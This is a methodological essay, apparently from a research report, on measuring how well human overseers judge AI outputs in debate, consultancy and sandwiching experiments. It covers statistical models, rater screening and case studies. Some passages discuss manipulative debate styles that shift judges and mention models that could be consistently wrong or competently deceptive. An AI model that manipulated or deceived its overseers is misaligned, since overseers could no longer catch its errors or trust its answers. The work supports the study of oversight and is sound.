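When there is no answer key, companies that collect preferences usually test raters for agreement. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT (2022), a predecessor of ChatGPT, and screened applicants partly on how often they ranked outputs the same way its researchers did. This kind of test favors applicants who pay attention, but also those who share the researchers' standards, and researchers can't tell from a high score which of the two produced it.

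Developers can also leave the screening to a supplier, as Bowman's team did with Surge AI, or filter the ratings instead of the people. *HelpSteer3-Preference* filters the ratings, keeping the three for each item that agree best. This again selects on the outcome, so agreement among the remaining ratings will overstate agreement among the raters.

### Overseers who answer with AI tools

An overseer who secretly consults a chatbot is no longer a non-expert in the sense the experiment requires. Their verdict comes partly from a second AI system that the researchers did not choose and cannot see.

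Carro and colleagues told participants not to use chatbots, the internet or any other outside source, a rule that relied on their honesty. The researchers examined 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer although the model's was wrong. In one of them, the participant had used an outside source, and others may have done so without leaving evidence. The freelancers in *Confirmation bias* could search the web but not use generative AI, and had to record their screens while they worked. Recording is a stronger safeguard, though it would miss a chatbot on a phone.

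The effect on a protocol gain depends on when people cheat. Suppose a share c of the pool copies from a chatbot with accuracy m, both before and after the protocol, while honest participants improve from h₀ to h₁. Then

measured baseline = (1 − c)h₀ + cm

measured gain = (1 − c)(h₁ − h₀)

If a fifth of participants copy all their answers from a chatbot that is right 85% of the time, and the rest improve from 50% to 65% accuracy, the baseline rises from 50% to 57% and the measured gain falls from 15 points to 12. If that fifth uses the chatbot only for final answers, the baseline stays at 50% and the measured gain rises to 19 points.

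The initial answers in Carro and colleagues' main debate condition give a rough upper limit on how many judges could have copied a chatbot's answers before the debate. At that point, the 47 judges with the correct general belief were right about the specific question 61.7% of the time. If those who didn't copy were guessing and the chatbot was right 85% of the time, as GPT-5.2 was, about a third of this group could have been copying. The real share is probably lower, because a correct general belief makes the specific question easier. The other 45 judges were right only 20% of the time, so few of them could have been copying. The initial answers can't rule out copying after judges read the debate.

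Participants who pasted debates into a chatbot and copied its verdict could have contributed to the main result of *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, an 8.6-point shift towards whichever side used a manipulative style. The researchers had tried each manipulated debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. A participant who pasted the debate into one of those six at random would have had at least a one-in-six chance of getting a verdict that the manipulation had changed. If a fifth of participants did this, they would account for at least 3 of the 8.6 points. There is no evidence that they did, and other chatbots might respond differently. But an experiment that didn't filter its debates this way would be less vulnerable to copying.

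Some common quality checks may favour participants who use AI. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* required written feedback in every round and advanced judges partly for expressing their reasoning well, which a chatbot can do for them. A minimum reading time doesn't prevent AI use either, since a participant can wait for the timer while the chatbot reads the debate.

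## Separating overseer differences from protocol effects

Screening narrows the differences between overseers but leaves plenty of them, so researchers also have to account for them in the analysis. The usual tool is a mixed model, a regression that treats the people in a study as a sample from a larger pool. When overseers judge items either with a protocol or under a baseline, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + βx + uⱼ + wᵢ + vⱼx

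where p is the probability that overseer j reaches the correct verdict on item i, and x is 1 under the protocol and 0 under the baseline. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct verdict, which is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.85 at 70% and 2.2 at 90%.

The mean μ is the log-odds for an average overseer judging an average item under the baseline, and β is what the protocol adds to it. The overseer term uⱼ is overseer j's lasting advantage or disadvantage under the baseline. The item term wᵢ is positive for easy items and negative for hard ones. The overseer-by-protocol term vⱼ is the difference between overseer j's gain from the protocol and the average gain β.

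For example, suppose μ is 0.4 and β is 0.8, and an overseer with u = 0.5 and v = −0.3 judges a hard item with w = −0.7. Under the baseline, the terms add up to 0.2, which gives 55% accuracy. Under the protocol, they add up to 0.7, which gives 67%. An average overseer would go from 43% to 62% on the same item, so this overseer is more accurate at baseline but gains less from the protocol.

Log-odds also help correct for the ceiling effect. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised the human judges' accuracy by 16 points and GPT-5.2's by 5.5, but in log-odds the gains are 0.66 and 0.52. Most of the contrast therefore comes from GPT-5.2's higher starting point, leaving little for v to explain. Claude Sonnet 4 started about as high and got worse with debate, which a ceiling can't explain. A developer who wants to know how many errors debate would prevent still needs the gain in points.

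Irving and Askell conjecture that debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses, which roughly means that u and v are positively correlated. Testing this requires estimating both terms, which few designs allow.

### Which terms a study can estimate

In *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) work out which terms researchers can estimate under each experimental design. Their full model has three further terms. One allows a protocol to help more on some items than on others. Another allows an overseer to be unusually good or bad at a particular item, perhaps because of how well they know the topic. The third allows a protocol to help a particular overseer more or less than usual on a particular item. The table applies their analysis to oversight experiments.

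| Term | What varies | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol effect, β | nothing; it is an average | random assignment to protocol and baseline |
| Overseer, u | accuracy between people | several judgements from each person |
| Item, w | difficulty between items | several judgements of each item |
| Overseer-by-protocol, v | gains between people | several judgements from each person under both the protocol and the baseline |
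| Item-by-protocol | gains between items | several judgements of each item under both |
| Overseer-by-item | each person's accuracy on particular items | the same person judging the same item more than once |
| Overseer-by-item-by-protocol | each person's gains on particular items | the same person judging the same item more than once under both |

The last two rows are rarely practical, because people remember the item and their answer. Without repeats, researchers can't distinguish an overseer's special knowledge of one topic from luck.

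The same is true of skill in general when each person gives only one verdict, as in the Carro and detective-story experiments. In one pool, everybody might be right 70% of the time, while in another, 70% of people might always be right and the rest always wrong. With one verdict per person, both pools produce 70% correct verdicts, so their data look identical. With two verdicts per person, 49% of the first pool would get both right, compared with 70% of the second.

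One verdict per person is nevertheless enough to estimate the average gain, but it gives researchers no direct estimate of u or v. They can still test whether the gain depends on something they measured separately, such as prior belief, and they need such information to reweight the result to another pool.

Studies that give each person many items under only one protocol can estimate how people differ in accuracy, but not how they differ in the benefit they get from the protocol. A judge who does unusually well at debate might be good at judging in general or might benefit unusually from debate, and we can't distinguish these without seeing how the same judge does without debate. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study answered questions both alone and with the model's help, so data like theirs can in principle separate general ability from benefit, although five people per task is very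 few.

Some evidence suggests that gains do vary in this way. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Riedl and Weidmann (2026) estimated people's ability to solve problems alone and with an AI system, and found that the ability to solve them with AI is a distinct trait. If this holds for oversight, testing people without assistance would be an imperfect way to choose overseers who will have it.

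Peh's group also point out that the usual statistical models leave out variation in the language model's own responses. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so each person gets one sample of its behaviour on each item. Someone may look skilled because the model happened to give good replies. If each person sees each item once, this luck is part of the residual error. Researchers can estimate it separately by replaying the same inputs many times.

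### How far off the usual error bars can be

Suppose an experiment compares two protocols, with 10 judges assigned to each and 20 judgements per judge. Average accuracy is 70%, and judges' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points. For simplicity, this example leaves out differences between items.

If the researchers treat all 200 judgements in each arm as independent, the variance of a single judgement, which is either right or wrong, is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The standard error of the difference between the arms is then

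√(0.21/200 + 0.21/200) = 0.046, or 4.6 points

But 20 judgements by one person are not independent, since a good judge is likely to get most of them right. The correct calculation starts with the variance of one judge's score. Lasting differences between judges contribute 0.1² = 0.01. The remaining 0.20 of the variance is chance, which averages out over 20 judgements to 0.20/20 = 0.01. Each judge's score therefore has a variance of 0.02, and with 10 judges in each arm the standard error is

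√(0.02/10 + 0.02/10) = 0.063, or 6.3 points

An observed difference of 10 points would have a p-value of about 0.03 with the first standard error and 0.11 with the second. If the two protocols were equally good, researchers using the first standard error would find a statistically significant difference about 16% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

Collecting more judgements from the same people can reduce the standard error only to a limit. With unlimited judgements, the chance part of each score disappears but the lasting part remains, which leaves a standard error of √(0.01/10 + 0.01/10) = 4.5 points. Doubling the number of judges, with 20 judgements each as before, adds only 400 judgements and gives the same standard error, √(0.02/20 + 0.02/20) = 4.5 points.

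#### The design effect

The general version of this correction uses the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of total variance that lies between overseers. Let σ² be the variance of one judgement. The sum of n judgements by the same person has a variance of nσ² from the individual judgements, plus ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different judgements. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the person's average:

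(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the judgements were independent, the variance would be σ²/n. The factor in square brackets, called the design effect, is how many times larger the true variance is. In the example, ρ = 0.01/0.21 = 0.048, so the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.048 = 1.9. Multiplying 4.6 by the square root of 1.9 gives 6.3 again. The 400 judgements therefore carry as much information as about 210 independent ones.

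Even an intraclass correlation as low as 0.048 has a large effect when each person makes many judgements. In the second study of *Confirmation bias*, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. With the same intraclass correlation, the design effect would be 3.2, and their 5,088 answers would estimate the pool's average accuracy about as precisely as 1,570 independent ones. Large online experiments that collect one judgement per person avoid this problem because their design effect is 1.

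Researchers with a fixed budget of 400 judgements could reduce the standard error from 6.3 to 4.9 points by recruiting 100 people and asking each for four. But each extra person costs money to recruit and train, and four judgements are too few to estimate anyone's skill well. Even with 20 judgements each, half the variance in the judges' scores in the example comes from luck, so a judge who scores 90% has an expected true accuracy of only 80%. Reducing luck's share of the variance to a fifth would take 80 judgements per judge.

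An experiment with few judges also gives an imprecise estimate of how much their accuracy varies. If the scores of the 20 judges varied exactly as much as expected, a 95% interval for the standard deviation of their true accuracy would run from about 4 to 18 points. An experiment of this size can't distinguish judges who are nearly equally accurate from a group in which some are close to guessing and others are almost always right.

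#### Giving each judge both protocols

Another way to reduce the error is to have every judge work under both protocols, so that a judge's general skill affects both averages equally and cancels out. If 20 judges each make 10 judgements under each protocol, the total is still 400. The standard error is 4.5 points if everyone gains the same amount, and about 5.0 if gains vary between judges with a standard deviation of 10 points. Unlike in the two-arm version, more judgements per judge could then reduce the error substantially, to as little as about 2.2 points.

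Judd and colleagues recommend this arrangement whenever it is feasible, but warn about order effects and about what participants carry over from one condition to the other. Both are serious worries in oversight experiments. A judge can't fairly assess the same question twice, and judges who do all their consultancies first may have improved generally by the time they reach the debates. A counterbalanced design deals with the first problem by giving each judge half of the items under one protocol and half under the other, with the halves swapped for other judges. Researchers can deal with the second by mixing or randomizing the order of the protocols.

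They also have to keep v in the model. Without it, the analysis assumes that everyone gains equally, and a few people with large gains can look like evidence of a general effect. In *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) simulated experiments with 24 people and either 12 or 24 items, in which a treatment had no average effect but affected individual people and items differently. Models that allowed for differences in overall level but not in response to the treatment found a significant effect 44% of the time with 12 items and 50% with 24. When the models also allowed for differences in response, the rate was about 6%. The simulated people and items differed a great deal in their responses, so the problem might be milder in a typical oversight study, but the false positive rate rose with more data per person.

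The same caution applies to Michael and colleagues, who used a fixed term for each judge's skill. That approach supports conclusions about judges outside the study only if everyone gains about equally from the protocol.

With little data, the full model may fail to converge, meaning the fitting procedure never reaches a stable solution. This happened in *Confirmation bias*. Barr's group found that researchers could safely drop the correlation between u and v, but not v itself. They also advised against removing a term just because it isn't statistically significant, since small experiments often fail to detect variation that exists. Instead of simplifying the model, researchers can use a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for every term. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* favours this approach for evaluations with noisy or limited data.

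### Items are a sample too

The argument about judges also applies to questions. *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Clark, 1973) criticised how researchers analysed experiments on language. To find out whether people recognise verbs faster than nouns, for instance, an experimenter might show 20 of each to a group of participants. The standard analysis at the time treated the participants as a sample but ignored that the words were a sample too. If the chosen verbs happened to be easy, the difference would show up reliably with new participants but disappear with new words.

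Judd, Westfall and Kenny's *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) extended the criticism to social psychology, where researchers often draw conclusions about whole groups of people from a handful of photographs. Their solution was a mixed model with terms for both people and stimuli, which Baayen, Davidson and Bates had introduced to language researchers in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items* (2008). In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found by simulation that in extreme cases a test that accounts for only people or only items produces false positives at ten or more times the intended rate.

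Using the same items under both protocols removes differences in item difficulty from the comparison, but not differences in how much the protocol helps on each item. The detective-story experiment had 369 judges but only four stories. If the effect of manipulation varied between stories with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the estimated average effect for stories in general could not fall below 10/√4 = 5 points, no matter how many judges took part.

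Judd and colleagues show that having few items limits an experiment's power, the probability of detecting a real effect, however many people take part. Suppose the effect is medium-sized (half a standard deviation), each item appears under only one condition, and items account for 30% of the variance. By their formula, power can't exceed roughly 20% with eight items or 70% with 32. They cite a meta-analysis of research on detecting lies in which the average study had 80 participants and 12 people for them to judge. Adding participants to such a study may increase its power very little.

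Asking everyone more questions is one solution, but judging a debate takes a long time. Judd's group suggest giving different questions to different people. If 30 people judge 15 questions each, they could all judge the same 15, or they could be split into three groups of ten, each with its own set. The second design covers 45 questions without giving anyone more work.

### Separating skill from disposition

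All these models predict whether a verdict is correct, so u mixes skill with disposition. Signal detection theory separates the two by assuming that an overseer accepts an answer if it seems more convincing than some cutoff. Correct answers seem more convincing on average than incorrect ones, but the two groups overlap. Skill is the distance between their averages, and disposition is where the overseer puts the cutoff.

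Researchers estimate both from the hit rate H, the share of correct answers the overseer accepts, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of incorrect answers the overseer accepts.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′, or sensitivity, measures skill. The criterion c is negative for people who tend to accept and positive for people who tend to reject. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. These formulas assume that impressions of correct and incorrect answers follow normal curves of equal width.

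Compare two judges, one more trusting than the other.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts correct answers | 80% | 95% |
| Accepts incorrect answers | 30% | 60% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| Criterion, c | −0.16 | −0.95 |
| Accuracy when half the answers are correct | 75% | 67.5% |
| Accuracy when three-quarters are correct | 77.5% | 81% |

The judges are almost equally skilled, yet A looks clearly better in the first case and B in the second. They are equally accurate when two-thirds of the answers are correct. Most consultancy experiments make the adviser wrong half the time, which puts judges like B at a disadvantage. A study that screened people on accuracy in such a task would select for suspicion as well as skill.

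Developers care about more than accuracy. If a model is right 90% of the time, B would judge about 90% of its answers correctly and A would judge 79% correctly. But B would catch only 40% of the model's errors, while A would catch 70%. If a missed error could be catastrophic, A might be the better overseer even though A rejects many good answers.

Disposition can also affect the measured gain from debate. Suppose that debate only gives the judge one independent impression of each answer, and that the judge picks the more convincing one. Signal detection theory predicts an accuracy of Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. A would score about 83% and B about 84%, because B no longer has a cutoff to set too low. Compared with consultancy where the adviser is wrong half the time, A would gain 8 points and B 16. In a mixed model, this would appear as a difference in how much each person benefits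 from debate, although the two have the same skill. The actual difference is probably smaller, because judges in real consultancies also see the alternative answer, which makes the consultancies less one-sided.

Researchers using this method have to record verdicts on correct and incorrect answers separately, and they need enough verdicts of each kind from each person. Someone who sees ten incorrect answers and accepts none has a false-alarm rate of zero, which makes d′ infinite. Peh and colleagues recommend a standard correction that adds half to the number of acceptances and one to the number of answers, which makes this person's false-alarm rate 0.5/11, or 4.5%.

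#### People who receive advice from AI

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed treating human oversight in general as signal detection, where the signal is an inaccurate or unfair output. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied the idea to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people's own judgement differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong.

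Those pooled rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.4 and a criterion of about +0.6, which means that participants could barely distinguish good advice from bad and were reluctant to take either. Always deferring to the AI would have made them right in about 62% of these disagreements, rather than about 52%. They could therefore have improved by accepting advice more often, as well as by judging it better.

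The best criterion favours accepting the AI's advice when the AI is more accurate than the person, and rejecting it when the AI is less accurate. Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference between low and high performers in their willingness to take advice, although one might expect weaker performers to be more willing. This suggests that people don't adjust their trust to their own ability.

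They also tested a procedure in which people never see the AI's answer. A person and the AI judge each case independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 points overall. The gain depended heavily on the pool of people. It was 8 points for those in the bottom third of unaided accuracy and 1.9 points for those in the top third, partly because a weak first judge often gets a stronger second judge to break the tie. The method works poorly when most people are close to guessing, as they were when trying to identify fake hotel reviews.

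### Multi-reader studies in radiology

Radiologists have faced much the same problem as researchers on scalable oversight. They want to know whether a new kind of scan leads to better diagnoses, but diagnoses also depend on who reads the scans and which patients are studied. To account for this, they use multi-reader multi-case studies, in which several radiologists read images from many patients. According to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, the US Food and Drug Administration required this design for evaluating imaging methods before they go on the market.

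In the fully crossed version, every reader interprets every patient's images under both methods. Researchers randomize the order and often wait at least a month before showing a reader the same case again, so that the reader is less likely to remember it. Oversight experimenters could try the same with debates, though a memorable plot may be harder to forget than a scan. In split-plot versions, each reader interprets only some of the cases, which reduces the work.

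*Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* describes a typical study as having four to ten radiologists, 25 to 100 cases with the disease, and 25 to 100 without it. The standard statistical methods treat both readers and cases as samples, so the conclusions apply to other radiologists and other patients. But Obuchowski (2000) calculated that four readers are usually too few when readers vary a lot. The required sample size depends on how much they vary, and *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) provides software to calculate it before a study begins.

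By these standards, the ten participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment and the 19 in Michael and colleagues' are reasonable sample sizes. But qualified radiologists have years of common training, while participants in oversight experiments may be recruited through a website and have no training in common. If they vary more than radiologists do, a study needs more of them.

Radiologists also have a way to separate skill from disposition. Readers rate how confident they are that each patient has the disease, and researchers calculate the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a reader gives a higher rating to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. Giving everyone high ratings doesn't help or hurt a reader's AUC. Under the assumptions above, judges A and B would have AUCs of 83% and 84%, the same numbers as in the simplified debate, because the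 AUC and the debate both compare one correct case with one incorrect case.

Michael and colleagues already recorded the probability each judge gave to each answer. For consultancy, the AUC would be the chance that a judge gives more credence to a consultant who is right than to one who is wrong. Researchers would need to calculate it separately for each judge, since pooling the ratings would mix trusting judges with suspicious ones.

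AUC and accuracy can lead to different conclusions. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* found that AUC improved modestly when radiologists had AI assistance, but diagnostic accuracy did not change significantly. The study collected both a rating and a yes-or-no decision for every case and treated readers and cases as samples. Collecting only decisions would have missed the improvement, and reporting only AUC might have exaggerated its practical value.

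### Item response and Dawid–Skene models

Without its protocol terms, the mixed model is nearly the same as the simplest item response model, which educational testers use to estimate both students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions. In that model, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the person's ability minus the item's difficulty. This makes scores comparable when people have answered different questions, which is useful if some judges happened to get harder debates.

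More elaborate versions let some items discriminate better than others between strong and weak judges, or set a minimum success rate c for people who don't know the answer:

P = c + (1 − c) × F

where F is the probability from the simpler model. With two possible answers, c is 50% for someone who guesses. Peh and colleagues derive how much information about a person's ability an item loses as c increases. At 50%, an item of just the right difficulty keeps only a third of its information, so researchers need three times as many items for the same precision. This is a real cost of the two-answer questions in most debate experiments. The minimum isn't strict, however, because a persuasive debater can push judges below 50%, as happened with *The Missing Briefcase*.

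When people give ratings instead of choosing answers, a related model adds a term for each rater's severity. Comparing two outputs side by side cancels severity, since a harsh rater is harsh to both, but it doesn't cancel a rater's preference for longer outputs. *Skewed Score* (2025) uses such regressions to compare human and automated graders. The regressions include a term for each combination of grader and graded model, so researchers can check whether an automated grader favours its own outputs.

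All of these methods except the severity models need an answer key. The model that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 also works without one. It assumes that every item has a true answer and that each rater has their own hit rate and false-alarm rate. The procedure starts with a rough guess at the answers, such as the majority vote. It estimates each rater's rates as if those answers were right, uses the rates to improve the answers, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

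Each rater's vote then counts according to how informative it is. A's acceptance of an answer multiplies the odds that it is correct by 80/30, or about 2.7, and B's by 95/60, or about 1.6. A's rejection divides the odds by 3.5 and B's by 8, because a rater as trusting as B rarely rejects a correct answer. If the odds were even beforehand and A accepts an answer that B rejects, the probability that it is correct is 25%, whereas a majority vote would be tied.

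The model needs several raters per item, and its basic form assumes that their errors are independent given the true answer. If the same argument misleads most raters, the model treats their shared mistake as the correct answer and estimates that the few who weren't misled are unreliable. The HelpSteer3 researchers' practice of keeping the three ratings that agree most closely has the same weakness, which only an outside check on the answers can reveal.

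## Experiments in which a model assists a non-expert

Bowman and colleagues ran the first test of the sandwiching design. Two groups of five people answered hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model that often got those questions wrong. One group had exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark that draws mostly on practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other had questions from QuALITY about stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the story. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it. Anything they learned while using the model would have raised their unassisted scores, so this order probably made it harder to find a benefit from the model's help.

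The table leaves out the two high scorers whom the team excluded. Every question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, voting | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best automatic method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
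| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Specialists (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored higher than they did unaided, and about 10 points higher than the model's best automatic score on each task. The specialists' scores are only a rough guide, because the exam score is a guess at how a committee of experts would do and the reading score comes from people with no time limit.

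All eight remaining participants scored above 71% with the model. Over 100 questions, the scores of equally accurate people would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4 points. In a group of four such people averaging 75%, the lowest would typically score about 71%. These results show no sign of lasting differences between the assisted participants, although four people per task is too few to rule them out.

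The model also raised people's confidence, from 54% to 80% on the exam questions and from 38% to 75% on the reading questions. With the model's help, confidence matched accuracy on the reading questions but exceeded it on the exam questions. The group's combined confidence reached the maximum of 99% on 84 exam questions, but the group got only 81% of them right.

### Answering what they know and deferring on the rest

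Participants told Bowman's team that they had cross-examined the model by asking for individual facts before asking for an answer, posing each option as a separate true-or-false question, and resetting the chat to see whether it would give the same answer. If these methods explain the gain, they might also work for people who know nothing about the subject.

Gabriel Recchia's group looked for evidence of this in the transcripts and reported the results in *Confirmation bias*. They also had data from a replication that Bowman's team ran with a stronger model. People sent the model fewer messages on the exam questions they got right than on those they got wrong.

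| | Messages when right | Messages when wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, original | 4.5 | 5.6 | 0.013 |
| Exam questions, replication | 3.6 | 5.8 | below 0.001 |
| Reading questions, original | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| Reading questions, replication | 4.4 | 4.6 | 0.16 |

Each extra message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct exam answer in the original data and 15% lower odds in the replication. In both datasets, accuracy was lower among people who sent more than one message and among those who reset the chat. The 2026 conference version of *Confirmation bias* adds that accuracy was highest when people sent no messages.

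Recchia's group suggest that participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This would let people with a model outperform both the model alone and people alone, even if nobody could tell a good argument from a bad one.

The transcripts don't prove this, because the tests adjust for neither question difficulty nor participant. People probably talk longer about hard questions and get more of them wrong, whatever their strategy. One talkative and inaccurate person could also have contributed to the pattern, though Bowman's team saw only modest variation in chat length between participants.

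A simple calculation makes the suggestion more plausible. Let k be the share of questions an overseer knows, m the model's accuracy, and g the chance of guessing correctly. If the overseer always recognises what they know and defers on everything else, then

accuracy alone = k + (1 − k)g

accuracy with the model = k + (1 − k)m

On the exam questions, people alone scored 57.2%. With g at 25%, this implies they knew 43% of the answers. The model was right 57.2% of the time when asked directly, so the formula predicts 43% + 57% × 57.2% = 75.6% for people with the model. They scored 75.4%.

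The match is this close partly by luck. The formula assumes that the model does equally well on questions people know and questions they don't. If it did worse on the questions they don't know, deference alone would have scored less than 75.6%, and the participants must have added something by questioning the model. But the result can be explained without assuming that they added anything.

Among people working alone on the exam questions, voting added 9 points, presumably because different people knew different things. Among people with the model, it added less than 3, as one would expect if they were deferring to the same model and copying the same mistakes. On the reading questions, voting instead added 1 point for people working alone and 9 for people with the model. Deference also explains the reading results less well because people could hardly know the answers to questions about stories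 they hadn't read. Many of them asked the model for quotations and searched the text to check them, which is closer to real oversight but requires a text to check.

#### Why the gain depends on the pool and the model

Under the deference rule, the gain depends on the baseline as follows:

gain over working alone = (1 − k)(m − g)

gain over the model = k(1 − m)

People who know more gain less from the model, because they need it less. The high scorer whom Bowman's team excluded from the exam group got 84% alone, which implies a k of 79%. By this rule, that person would have scored 91% with the model, a gain of 7 points, compared with 18 for the others.

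The gain over the model, by contrast, comes entirely from questions that the overseer can answer and the model gets wrong, so it grows with the overseer's knowledge and shrinks as the model improves.

| Share of answers the overseer knows | Model right 57% of the time | 75% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| 20% | 8.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 43% | 18.5 | 10.8 | 4.3 | 0.4 |
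| 70% | 30.1 | 17.5 | 7.0 | 0.7 |

This is the gain that matters for supervising a model, since people who copy the model's answers can't correct them. The decline could also be faster than in the table if the model improves by learning common knowledge first, because it would soon make most of its mistakes on questions the overseers can't answer either.

k can vary widely between pools, as scores on GPQA show. GPQA is a benchmark of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% of the questions correctly, or 74% after discounting questions they later recognised as flawed. Highly skilled non-experts scored 34%, despite unrestricted web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. The 65% and 34% scores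 imply a k of 53% for the specialists and 12% for the non-experts. If both groups followed the deference rule with a model that was right 60% of the time, the specialists would beat the model by 21 points and the non-experts by 5.

Researchers often use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. It includes only questions that both specialists answered correctly and most of the non-experts did not, so using those same answers to compare the two groups would exaggerate the gap in their accuracy.

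### Overseers who know little about the questions

For their first study, Recchia's group wanted questions that participants couldn't answer from what they already knew, so they chose contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions, one on each subject, first alone and then after chatting with GPT-3.5. The researchers had asked the model the questions directly beforehand, and they gave each person three that it had answered correctly and one that it had answered incorrectly.

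People alone scored 55%, barely better than guessing. With the model they scored 71%, significantly less than the model's own 75% (p = 0.007), so they would have done better by copying all of the model's answers. The deference rule, with a k of 10%, predicts a score of 77.5%.

One reason for the shortfall may be that people couldn't tell what they knew. On questions where they initially said they were not just guessing, they were right only 60% of the time. The model was right 75% of the time, so anyone who kept such an answer when the model disagreed was relying on the less accurate source.

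Participants nevertheless had some ability to spot errors. They gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (37.5%) where the model's original answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy implies that they accepted about 82% of its correct answers and 62% of its incorrect ones. The researchers read the 72 conversations and found that in 20, the model had switched to the right answer and argued for it. In 40 others, participants had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both. The remaining 12 included misclicks and lucky guesses. Recchia's group point out that people would find fewer contradictions if the model were consistently mistaken or competently deceptive.

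#### Arguments for both answers

Half of the participants also read an argument by the model for each answer before chatting. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned tests showed no significant benefit. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments made people more accurate on questions the model had got wrong (p < 0.001).

People who read both arguments moved towards the model's original answer by 1.07 in log-odds, rather than 1.60. There was no evidence that the arguments made them better at distinguishing the model's right answers from its wrong ones (p = 0.48). The arguments may therefore have reduced trust more than they improved skill, and how much lower trust helps depends on how often the model is wrong. The arguments also made people's final probabilities less accurate on average, probably because deferring confidently to a model that is usually right improves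 accuracy.

#### Which people did better

Of the four reasoning tests, numeracy predicted accuracy best, with a correlation of 0.25. Syllogistic reasoning, or judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises, had a correlation of 0.15. Accuracy had no significant relation to the other two tests: the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions invite a quick wrong answer, and a logic puzzle based on a video game. When the researchers added numeracy and syllogistic reasoning to their regression models, neither significantly predicted the outcomes.

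If people's true accuracies had a standard deviation of 10 points, luck would account for more than four-fifths of the variance in their four-question scores, and a correlation of 0.25 between numeracy and those scores would correspond to about 0.6 between numeracy and true accuracy. The correlation also implies that some lasting differences in skill exist, because if everyone were equally skilled, numeracy could be related to accuracy only by chance. If the correlation is exactly 0.25, the standard deviation must be at least 6 points, but the uncertainty in the correlation would allow as little as 2.5.

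The planned mixed models should have measured differences between participants directly, since they had a term for each participant and each question. The two models for accuracy failed to converge. The models for the probability assigned to the correct answer converged with a singular fit, which usually means that the data couldn't support one of the terms and the software set its variance to zero. Recchia's group therefore also reported simpler models without these terms. These treat each person's answers as independent of each other, so their p-values may be too small or too large.

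The researchers also had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's way of questioning on 72 new questions, where it normally scored 75%. Its score rose to 84.9% when it imitated one participant who had held unusually long conversations. This was the best of 192 results, so it may be partly luck. The longer conversations may also have given the model more chances to reconsider its answers.

### How a model's answer narrows the spread

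*Confirmation bias* includes a second study in which fewer people each answered many more questions. The 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban translation. For each question, they gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 argued for the answer it selected as correct and was right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to research to help them check its answer.

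The list didn't help, as freelancers with it scored 73% and those without it scored 74%. Specialists who reviewed the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. In both groups, online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as support.

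A separate group of ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more.

| Group | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer | about half of 106 | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer and research list | about half of 106 | 73% | 6 points |
| No AI | 10 | 73% | 12 points |

Two of the ten scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers. Two others scored 50.0% and 58.3%, lower than 98% of those 106 people.

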